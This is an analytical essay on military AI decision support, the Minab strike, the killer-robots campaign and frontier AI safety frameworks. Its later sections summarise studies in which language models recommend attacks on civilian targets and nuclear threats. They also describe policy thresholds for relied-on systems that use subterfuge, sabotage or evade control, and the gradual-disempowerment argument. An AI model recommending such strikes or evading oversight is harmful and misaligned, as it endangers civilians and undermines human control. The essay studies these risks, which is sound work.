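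Some targeting experts want more automation in response. Software could compare every entry on a target list with public maps and refer anything odd to a person. This check would have been useful at Minab because it does not depend on a reviewer becoming suspicious. It would work best as a condition for approving a strike, because commanders under pressure could otherwise skip it, as they can skip vetting now.

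### Congress and the unpublished investigation

Democrats in Congress were the first to demand an explanation. In early March 46 senators wrote to the Pentagon, and the House Democrats' letter followed on 12 March. Besides the question about Maven, the House members asked whether the Pentagon planned to investigate the strike as a possible war crime, according to Albergotti. An honest mistake about a building is not usually a war crime, but attackers must still do everything feasible to verify a target, and an internet search was very likely feasible.

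An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school. Trump at first tried to blame Iran. By 11 March a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault, and in April independent investigators sent their findings to Central Command. An official told CNN that the further delay was due to the number of failures, some of which went back years. Four months after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame or released anything.

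On 13 July, lawmakers publicly demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would be withheld until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months (as relayed by Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The elections have passed, and the report does not appear to be public.

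By then, two federal courts had ruled on whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic, the maker of Claude, partly because a company that loses government business can sue and obtain the government's documents, as Anthropic did, while members of a minority party in Congress can do little more than write letters. Congress could still change the rules. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to keep records that could help investigators after a strike like the one on Minab, but those records would not have alerted anyone reviewing the target to the analyst's 2019 note.

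## Whether the campaign caused the gap in scrutiny

Liu (2024) argues in *Military AI Governance* that the image of the killer robot helped start talks at the UN but is "now distorting and narrowing the debate" on military AI. Liu, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, wrote this two months after +972 Magazine's report on Lavender. Her main evidence is that observers treated Lavender as an autonomous weapon. That mistake may have confused the debate, but it also drew attention to the software, so it is weak evidence of neglect. A better test is to compare the cases and ask whether other causes explain them as well as the campaign does.

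### Five cases compared

| Case | What drew attention | What largely escaped it | Rules on the software, besides the law of war | When scrutiny of decision support began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2017–18 | Google's part in military work | Error rates, and how analysts used the labels | General Pentagon procedures, but not Directive 3000.09 | 2018, from Google's staff and outside academics |
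| Libya, 2020 | The Kargu-2 drone | The intelligence work that helped defeat Haftar | Not publicly known | It did not |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Drones | Delta, Kropyva and Palantir's software | Not publicly known | About 2024, in academic reviews |
| Gaza, since 2023 | Gospel and Lavender | Earlier use of such software | The army's own directives | Late 2023 |
| Iran, 2026 | Claude | An outdated target database | US targeting doctrine, with optional vetting | Within two weeks of the first strikes |

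None of the armed forces in these cases is known to have been under a binding rule written specifically for targeting software. The campaign was active throughout, so it cannot explain why the software drew heavy scrutiny in three cases and little or none in Libya and Ukraine. In the three cases with heavy scrutiny, insiders or a supplier had made a dispute public: Google's employees, Israeli intelligence officers and Anthropic. Nobody seems to have done so in Libya or Ukraine. The campaign could still have lowered scrutiny everywhere, but comparing these cases would not reveal that.

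Events in 2021 allow a more direct comparison. That May, newspapers around the world reported that a Kargu-2 drone might have hunted people down by itself, though nobody has proved that it did. Downey (2025) writes in *The alibi of AI* that Israel's automated target recognition had been in service in Gaza since at least the same year. It received little international scrutiny until the war that began in 2023. This difference is what one would expect if the idea of killer robots held the press's attention, but editors might have preferred the story of a lone machine even without the campaign.

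### Rival explanations

Secrecy is an obvious alternative explanation for the gap, but some evidence counts against it. Wood and colleagues had to rely on educated guesses for the more secret systems in their survey of military AI, and the Pentagon has declined to answer questions about Maven. However, Israeli officers had publicly described their target machine before the war in Gaza. The Pentagon also announced in late February 2024 that it had used AI to identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, according to The Cipher Brief's *Futuristic Targeting is Already Here*.

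Armed forces are secretive about autonomous weapons too, but weapons leave wreckage that outsiders can examine. Ukrainian specialists were able to find the computer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, for example. Nobody can recover a target list from a bomb crater, so secrecy hides decision-support software more effectively than it hides weapons. Secrecy probably explains much of the gap in scrutiny in cases where no insider has spoken.

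Governments may also have wanted to keep useful software out of the talks. In a February 2025 essay, SIPRI suggested that many states might see the Geneva group's narrow scope and consensus rule as advantages. The last-minute removal in September 2026 of the requirement for humans to review AI-selected targets supports this. But some of the same governments also resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. States' interests therefore help explain why neither autonomous weapons nor decision-support systems have a treaty, but not why only autonomous weapons got twelve years of meetings. The US Political Declaration of 2023 also fits this explanation poorly, because the United States has a great deal of targeting software and still chose to launch a text that covers it, though not a binding one.

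General-purpose analysis tools are hard to define and even harder to ban. According to SIPRI's essay, some people had argued that decision support already fell within the Geneva mandate. The essay warned that adding the software could reopen the question of what an autonomous weapon is and take the group "back to square one". This warning is the nearest thing to evidence that the mandate kept decision support out of the group's discussions, although the essay does not describe a formal proposal that failed. However, a policy can cover such software without a settled definition, as Britain's policy on military AI does without first deciding where decision support begins. Campaigners also began their work on autonomous weapons even though those were hard to define.

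Decision support may also have received less scrutiny because there was little to scrutinise until recently. Blanchard and Bruun call it a relatively novel topic in global policy, and they connect concern about it to the wider debate on AI in society. Maven fits this explanation because it began only in 2017, four years after the campaign's launch. Ukraine fits it less well, since Kropyva was in wide use by 2022 and has still had little scrutiny. Campaigners had also taken up autonomous weapons when hardly any existed, so being at an early stage does not by itself keep a technology off the agenda. But because decision support developed later, the neglect that matters most ran from about 2017 to late 2023, rather than from the campaign's launch.

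### Whether a human's approval reassured people

According to Opinio Juris' *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024), decision support is not a formal topic in the UN debate because, in theory, humans make the targeting decisions. Israeli and American officials have defended the software in the same way. Even Liu, who wants more scrutiny, thinks decision support may pose a smaller accountability problem because it is designed to leave the decision to a person.

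If the campaign had created this belief, its framing would have been harmful, but the law of war already assigned these judgements to people, and the Pentagon's 2012 directive predates the campaign's launch. Officials had good reason to mention the human role even without the campaign. Such assurances also didn't persuade everyone, since thousands of Google employees rejected the one their managers gave about Project Maven.

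If people worried mainly about the absence of a human, software that planned and carried out cyberattacks by itself should have alarmed them as much as an armed drone. But Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that specialists in military ethics concentrated on physical weapons and neglected autonomous cyber agents, even though software can copy itself and needs no fuel or ammunition. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, but killer robots were also largely hypothetical in 2013.

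If Dubber and Lazar are right, scrutiny depended more on whether a system had a body than on whether it had a human in the loop. That would count against the theory that the campaign reassured people about systems with human approval. It would fit the simpler idea that the phrase "killer robots" made people picture a physical machine. It would also fit arms control's long habit of dealing with one physical weapon at a time, which the campaign inherited. However, Dubber and Lazar were arguing for more attention to their own subject and did not measure how much it had received.

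### Crowding out and spillover

Attention to killer robots could have drawn attention away from decision support, an effect called crowding out. It could also have helped scrutiny of decision support through spillover, in which people reuse concepts built for one issue, such as meaningful human control, when they take up the next.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found both in their comparison of six weapons campaigns. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch tried to build a campaign on small arms, but other groups were occupied with landmines. The two founded a network with six other organisations in October 1998, after states had signed the landmine treaty. The campaign against nuclear weapons launched in 2007 but got little help from the cluster munitions campaigners until their treaty came into force in August 2010.

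Contrary to that pattern, Stop Killer Robots raised targeting software without waiting for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It did so in Geneva in August 2024, four months after the Lavender report, when no treaty was close. Campaigners had likewise taken up killer robots while other campaigns, on nuclear and explosive weapons, were both running in 2013. Competition for staff and money seems to delay and weaken work on an issue without always blocking it. Campaigners usually look for a new subject when their last campaign winds down, but with decision support, the war in Gaza came first and the campaign widened its mandate afterwards.

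The campaign's members also worked on issues other than killer robots. The best-connected member, by the researchers' measure, was the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. In June 2017 its disarmament website mentioned "nuclear ban negotiations" 228 times and "killer robots" 28 times. Diplomats were negotiating a nuclear ban that month, which exaggerates the difference. But if another issue was drawing that organisation's attention away from targeting software, it was more likely to be nuclear weapons than killer robots.

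Crowding out is easier to see in diplomacy. In a 2024 post on the ICRC's blog, Viveros Álvarez criticised AI decision support in targeting. The introduction to the post attributed a decade of focus on autonomous weapons partly to the Geneva talks. Shany recalls in *Red Herring, Meaningful Human Control and the Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate* that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly appealed to states on 5 October 2023 to agree rules on autonomous weapons by 2026. Two days later Hamas attacked Israel, and the war that followed made decision support a public issue.

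The diplomatic calendar still influences what campaigners focus on. By mid-November 2026, Human Rights Watch had already endorsed a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI. But in the week before the review conference, its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) again put autonomous weapons first, because those were what the conference could act on.

Spillover has been strongest in ideas and people. In an earlier case, veterans of the cluster munitions campaign brought their humanitarian arguments to the work on nuclear weapons and began collecting survivors' testimonies. According to Blanchard and Bruun, some of the work on autonomous weapons also applies to decision support, including clear chains of command, audit trails and ways to investigate harmful incidents. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025) gave decision support particular attention in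 a briefing on military AI. Shortly before the November conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* what a text on autonomous weapons would mean for algorithmic warfare more generally.

Critics of targeting software could draw on concepts from the debate over autonomous weapons, but these did not give them a complete set of rules. Blanchard and Bruun note that the older debate paid little attention to how far an officer may rely on a machine's estimate when making a legal judgement.

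### King's case for decision support, and the reply

Anthony King of the University of Exeter thinks attention went to the wrong technology, but he does not blame the campaign. In *Digital Targeting* (2024), he argues that armed forces have used AI mainly to process data for intelligence and targeting, and that concern about lethal autonomous weapons is exaggerated. He found that American, British and NATO policy documents gave data higher priority than robots. He also examined two operations, using interviews with people involved in the first.

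In that operation, the British Army helped with COVID testing in Liverpool in late 2020. About 2,000 soldiers had to decide where to put test centres in a city of half a million people. They started with sites the council had already made available, then used population density, and later looked for traces of the virus in waste water. Their commander compared this to searching for the Taliban. The operation illustrates well how data can direct scarce resources, but it is weak evidence about targeting, because a badly placed test centre does not kill anyone. In King's other case, the American 18th Airborne Corps used AI-processed data to help Ukrainian forces find Russian targets, many of which the Ukrainians then hit with artillery or rockets.

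King (2025), in *AI, Automation, and War*, makes the argument at greater length and concludes that AI will not replace human commanders and combatants. The book draws on interviews with more than 120 people in the United States, Britain and Israel (123 according to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation*, 126 according to a review by Alnajar). Such access is rare in a secretive field. But people who build or command these systems have reasons to emphasise that humans remain in charge, and governments may prefer to publish strategies about data rather than about machines that kill.

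Those who expect decision support to lead to autonomy can accept much of King's description of the present. They argue that each improvement in finding targets makes the human a greater source of delay, and that jamming makes the link to that human a weakness. The academics who supported Google's employees in 2018 made a similar prediction about Project Maven. King also wrote that autonomous weapons were likely to become more important, so the two sides disagree largely about how soon that will happen.

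The spread of AI guidance among Ukrainian drones since 2025 supports the view that autonomy would come sooner, as does the Pentagon's reported new targeting doctrine. But pilots still choose the target for most of Ukraine's AI-guided drones, which is closer to King's account than to a battlefield of independent swarms.

Alnajar objects instead that King's own evidence from Gaza undermines the distinction between helping humans and replacing them. An officer who has 20 seconds to check that a target is male is mostly approving the software's choice. Alnajar attributes 428 targets a day to Lavender, although that figure matches the army's overall rate of attack. The objection does not depend on the figure. King answers that when commanders defer to AI, "that is a collective human choice". That is a good reason to hold the commanders responsible, but, as Alnajar points out, it does not mean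 that anyone exercised meaningful oversight of a particular strike.

King explains the misplaced attention by saying that the drone swarm "captured the scholarly imagination". If autonomous machines fascinate scholars, journalists and campaigners alike, that fascination could have produced both the campaign and the neglect of software, without either causing the other. Carpenter's finding that most Americans already opposed autonomous weapons in May 2013 is consistent with this.

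### What a causal test would need

The campaign probably helped direct diplomats' time towards weapons, because it pressed for a treaty on them in a forum that could discuss little else. There is much less reason to blame it for the lack of national rules on targeting software or for the press's late interest. Secrecy and the difficulty of telling the story explain both at least as well. Nobody has yet done the research that could separate these causes.

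To test whether the campaign caused the gap, researchers would first have to measure attention to autonomous weapons and to decision support in the same way, starting before 2012. They could use news stories, parliamentary questions, grants and staff time. They could then compare countries where the campaign became active early with countries where it arrived late or hardly at all. Governments that welcome campaigners may also care more about arms control, so researchers should compare changes over time rather than levels of regulation.

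Sudden bursts of news about killer robots would help test whether the campaign caused the gap, because campaigners did not choose their timing. If killer robots crowd out other subjects, coverage of targeting software should have fallen after the Kargu-2 headlines of May 2021. If attention to killer robots mainly spreads to related subjects, that coverage should have risen. However, there may have been too few stories about the software beforehand for a fall to be detectable.

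An experiment could test whether the framing reassures people. Researchers would show some officials or members of the public a message about killer robots and others an unrelated message, then ask both groups how concerned they would be about an officer who approves targets from a computer's list. If the first group was less concerned, that would show that the framing can have this effect, but not that it did so between 2013 and 2023.

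To establish whether the campaign caused the gap, researchers would need records from the time, such as rejected grant applications, drafts of the Geneva mandate and minutes of the campaign's steering committee. A letter from a funder who rejected work on targeting software because they already funded work on killer robots would be direct evidence of crowding out, but no such letter appears to be public.

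## What the pattern implies for frontier AI risks

Debate about frontier AI would repeat the pattern of the killer robots debate if it focused on systems that act alone while officials came to depend on systems that advise them. The company policies, laws and government statements of 2025 and 2026 only partly repeat that pattern, because they do cover AI advice when the user has bad intentions or the model might work against its users. They mostly leave out cases where a well-meaning official accepts a model's unintended error, as the officer did with the grain store.

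### What triggers scrutiny

Company safety frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Two current frameworks, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), set capability levels that trigger extra precautions. Governments have also begun to ask for human control of AI in general, as the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, did on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

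| Text | What triggers scrutiny | Does it cover a model's honest mistake in advising an official? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical or biological weapons; possible sabotage by systems people rely on; automated research | No, unless the advice amounts to sabotage |
| Google | Help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | No, unless someone misuses the model or it is misaligned |
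| California's SB 53 | Help with weapons of mass destruction; serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight; evading control | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | The most capable general-purpose models; listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | Yes for the listed civilian uses, but military AI is exempt |
| Burnham's statement | AI that improves itself without human direction | Not mentioned |

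Many of the risks that worry frontier AI companies come from a model's advice. If a model coaches someone through making a pathogen, for example, a human still carries out every physical step. The companies therefore don't assume that AI is safe as long as a human acts on its output. But they mostly look for bad intentions in the user or the model, so they may miss the risk from a targeting officer who has no bad intentions but trusts a ranked list.

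Anthropic's policy comes closest to treating reliance itself as a danger. One of its four thresholds concerns systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets and can, to some degree, act independently and use subterfuge. Anthropic worries that such a system could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. It expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies and perhaps later in governments. The officer with eighty entries to clear also relies heavily on software, but misjudging a warehouse is neither sabotage nor a global catastrophe. The policy leaves lesser harms to the company's usage rules, and the two restrictions in Anthropic's Pentagon contract would not have barred the officer's list either.

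Google's category of harmful manipulation is also relevant, because a model can manipulate people just by talking to them. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced it for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the category exploratory and described experiments that measured people's attitudes before and after a model tried to steer them, with a comparison group that had no AI. Researchers could use much the same design to measure how far officials follow sincere but wrong advice.

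SB 53 most resembles the old definition of a killer robot. One part of its definition of catastrophic risk covers serious crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". As in Geneva, much then depends on how little a person can do and still count as overseeing the system. The EU AI Act addresses this problem more directly by requiring developers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the systems make recommendations. The guidelines in the House draft of the American defence bill would do something similar for the armed forces.

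Burnham was responding to a different danger, that AI might soon develop its successors with little or no human involvement. He had good reason to take it seriously, as the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham proposed four guardrails for an agreement among the G20 countries. The first is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. A minister who reads a fluent but false summary cannot tell that anything is wrong, so this guardrail would have to cover advice to be effective. The G20 could easily spend as long defining human control of AI as diplomats in Geneva have spent defining human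 control of weapons.

### Whether dramatic risks distract from present ones

Critics of the debate about extinction from AI make much the same complaint as critics of the campaign against killer robots. *Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical reply to the former, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The complaint includes a psychological claim that researchers have tested.

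*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed ratings compared with the control group.

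| Rating | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | -0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

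"Correction" here means an adjustment for testing many hypotheses at once, since some will look significant by chance. Only the 0.42-point fall in May supports the distraction theory, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes fairly summarized the results by saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The June experiment repeated the main parts of the first two, but no independent replication appears to be public.

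These results weaken the idea that a frightening story makes other risks seem mild. They are much less informative about whether work on one risk crowds out work on others, because participants could rate every harm as serious without choosing between them. A diplomat who spends 30 days discussing autonomous weapons cannot spend the same days on targeting software, however worried they are about it. Reading five headlines may also affect people differently from working for years under a mandate or a grant. The immediate harms in the experiments, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses, were already familiar. An issue few people have heard of, as targeting software was before 2023, may be easier to displace.

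Extinction also seems a poor parallel to killer robots, because killer robots attracted journalists from the beginning, while extinction may not hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for communications and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see nothing of their own lives in the story. Concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want the public's support have a practical reason to talk about nearer harms.

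### Language models as military advisers

Researchers have begun to test how language models would behave if armed forces relied on their advice. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, warned that debates over lethal autonomy risked overlooking this use, and built a simulation to study it. In each run, one model played all six invented countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each turn, it chose up to three actions for every country from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to attacks on military, dual-use and civilian targets. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, dividing the runs equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

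LLaMA attacked at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini in a sixth. LLaMA averaged 3.47 such attacks per run and Gemini 0.90. Six countries could take up to 252 actions in a run, so these choices were rare, but no lawful adviser should offer them. The average expected death toll from a strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall based these death tolls on three historical cases for each type of target, so they are useful mainly for comparing models.

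The setup may have made the models look worse than they are. Half of the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges could have encouraged aggression. The study had no human comparison group, and all three models are now old. The models were also making decisions for a country instead of advising a person who could reject the advice.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. The scenarios included legal dilemmas such as human shields and military objectives next to protected buildings. In situations that tested a legal limit, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a lawful recommendation 92 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31 and 38.5 per cent. Compressing the weakest to save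 memory cut its score from 31 to 7.5 per cent. This matters because forces at the front may need models that work without a network.

Most violations happened because a model failed to identify a legal limit that applied, so a human reviewer would have to notice what the model's answer left out. The scores should be read with some caution because three of the tested models also served as judges, although they used checklists written by military lawyers. The best model's 8 per cent failure rate comes from deliberately hard cases, so it is not an estimate for ordinary targets.

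Knowing the law is easier for models than applying it. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 519 multiple-choice questions based on American rules on the law of war, the use of force and military ethics. Average scores ranged from about 81 to 95 per cent. One question describes an attack likely to cause 15 civilian casualties, and the correct answer restates the rule of proportionality. A commander would want to know whether that many casualties would be excessive in that particular case, which a multiple-choice question cannot settle.

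Nuclear weapons offer the clearest example of a rule about human control that does not cover advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use these weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models could still influence the assessments and options those humans receive. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of answers. These were overwhelmingly threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of answers. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found a similar gap in simulated crises, where models often threatened to use nuclear weapons but rarely started an all-out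 nuclear war. However, they never made even a symbolic concession when they were losing.

Inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An official who asks once sees one confident recommendation and cannot tell that a second attempt might have produced a different one. Software could run the question several times and show any disagreement, which would take little extra computing and give the official a reason to think again. Scale AI helped produce the benchmark used in this test and also builds planning systems for the Pentagon, so it is well placed to try this.

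These studies test models by themselves, and none measures how officers respond to the advice. That is a serious gap, because the harm depends on both the advice and the response. If officers defer to a machine as readily as people did in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment, a model that is usually right could still do great damage when it is wrong.

### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues, whose 2025 paper Dubber and Lazar summarise, think reliance on AI could become dangerous even if no single piece of advice causes a disaster. They call this "gradual disempowerment". They argue that as AI outperforms people in more roles, institutions will need people less. Economies, cultures and governments have served human interests partly because they depended on human participation, so people would lose influence over them as that dependence weakened. They don't think this would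 require a sudden leap in AI's abilities or any hostility towards humans.

If commanders replaced most of the analysts in a targeting cell because the software did the work well, the remaining officers could still reject a recommendation, but they would have nobody to produce a different one. After a few years, hardly anyone would know how to do the analysis by hand, so the officers would be much less able to use the formal authority they still had.

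Dubber and Lazar object that such arguments show a catastrophe is conceivable but give people little to act on. They say the arguments depend on a long chain of conditional probabilities, and that unless AI advances abruptly, people could wait for clearer signs. This is a good criticism of the argument as a prediction about civilisation, but it is less convincing about a particular institution, where the signs can be measured and people can lose the skills needed to change course while they wait.

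Two other objections apply even to a single institution. The first is that people choose to delegate, as King argues about commanders, and can choose to stop. The second is that good advice can increase a person's influence over events. An officer whose software finds the families in the grain store has more control over who dies than one who never learns of them. Both objections assume that people can still judge the advice and manage without it. A defence ministry could check this by inserting known errors into a sample of recommendations and counting how many its staff catch, or by having a team work for a week without the software. If the team can no longer do the job, the ministry has lost control, even though its organisation chart still shows people in charge.

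### Where the comparison fails

An armed drone and a target list are different products, and diplomats could write rules for one while ignoring the other. Frontier models are harder to separate by use. Wood and colleagues quote Paul Scharre's description of AI as a "general-purpose enabling technology, like electricity", and the same model can summarise a report, write software or control a computer. A developer's tests of a model can be useful for both advisory and autonomous uses, but developers cannot learn from them how much time an officer will have to check the model's output.

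Frontier models also come from only a few developers, while many companies and armies can build drones. If those few developers required customers to keep logs or test systems with their users, the requirements would cover much of the market. But the developers' leverage is limited. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

Most importantly, advisory and autonomous systems are merging. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses language models and AI agents to wargame possible operations and draft plans and orders. Its developers have built in human oversight. But once a program can draft an order and has access to the system that sends it, removing the human may take only a change of settings, as with the Patriot's two modes. A policy that covered only advice or only autonomy would then fail. People who worry about AI acting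 alone therefore also have reason to examine advisory systems, since some of today's assistants will become autonomous agents when they are given more permissions.

### Choosing what to put on the agenda

The history of military AI suggests some questions to ask before choosing a risk to work on. The table applies them to the danger Burnham described and to language models that advise on targets. The answers are judgements based on the evidence so far.

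| Question | AI that improves itself | Language models that advise on targets |
|---|---|---|
| Could the harm happen even if a person approved each step? | Yes, if people cannot understand what they approve | Yes, if they have only seconds or no independent evidence |
| How much do people already depend on it? | Burnham says it may be approaching | More than 100,000 people use Maven, though not all for targeting |
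| Would outsiders learn of a failure? | Only if developers had to report it | Rarely, because armed forces keep the records secret |
| Who could reduce the risk? | A few developers and their governments | Armed forces, legislatures and the same developers |
| What would waiting cost? | Possibly a permanent loss of control | Deaths in current wars, and the loss of staff who can check the output |

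The first question would have been the most useful in 2013, because it helps identify dangers that a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover. The second helps people avoid neglecting ordinary technology already in use, but it should not be the only criterion, since a preventive ban has to come early.

If secrecy would prevent outsiders from detecting a failure, campaigners should ask for logs, incident reports and independent access before arguing over definitions. Otherwise, the risks with the most visible accidents will keep getting the most attention. A risk that several institutions can reduce may need less from any one campaign, but someone has to take responsibility for a risk that no institution's mandate covers.

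These questions don't produce a score, and two risks can both deserve attention. When they do, funders and officials should ask what other work they would drop to make room, because competition for staff and money has delayed arms campaigns before. Sometimes they would have to drop little, because one measure can address both risks. For example, a requirement to test how people respond to a model's errors would help both a general who relies on its target list and a laboratory that relies on its research.
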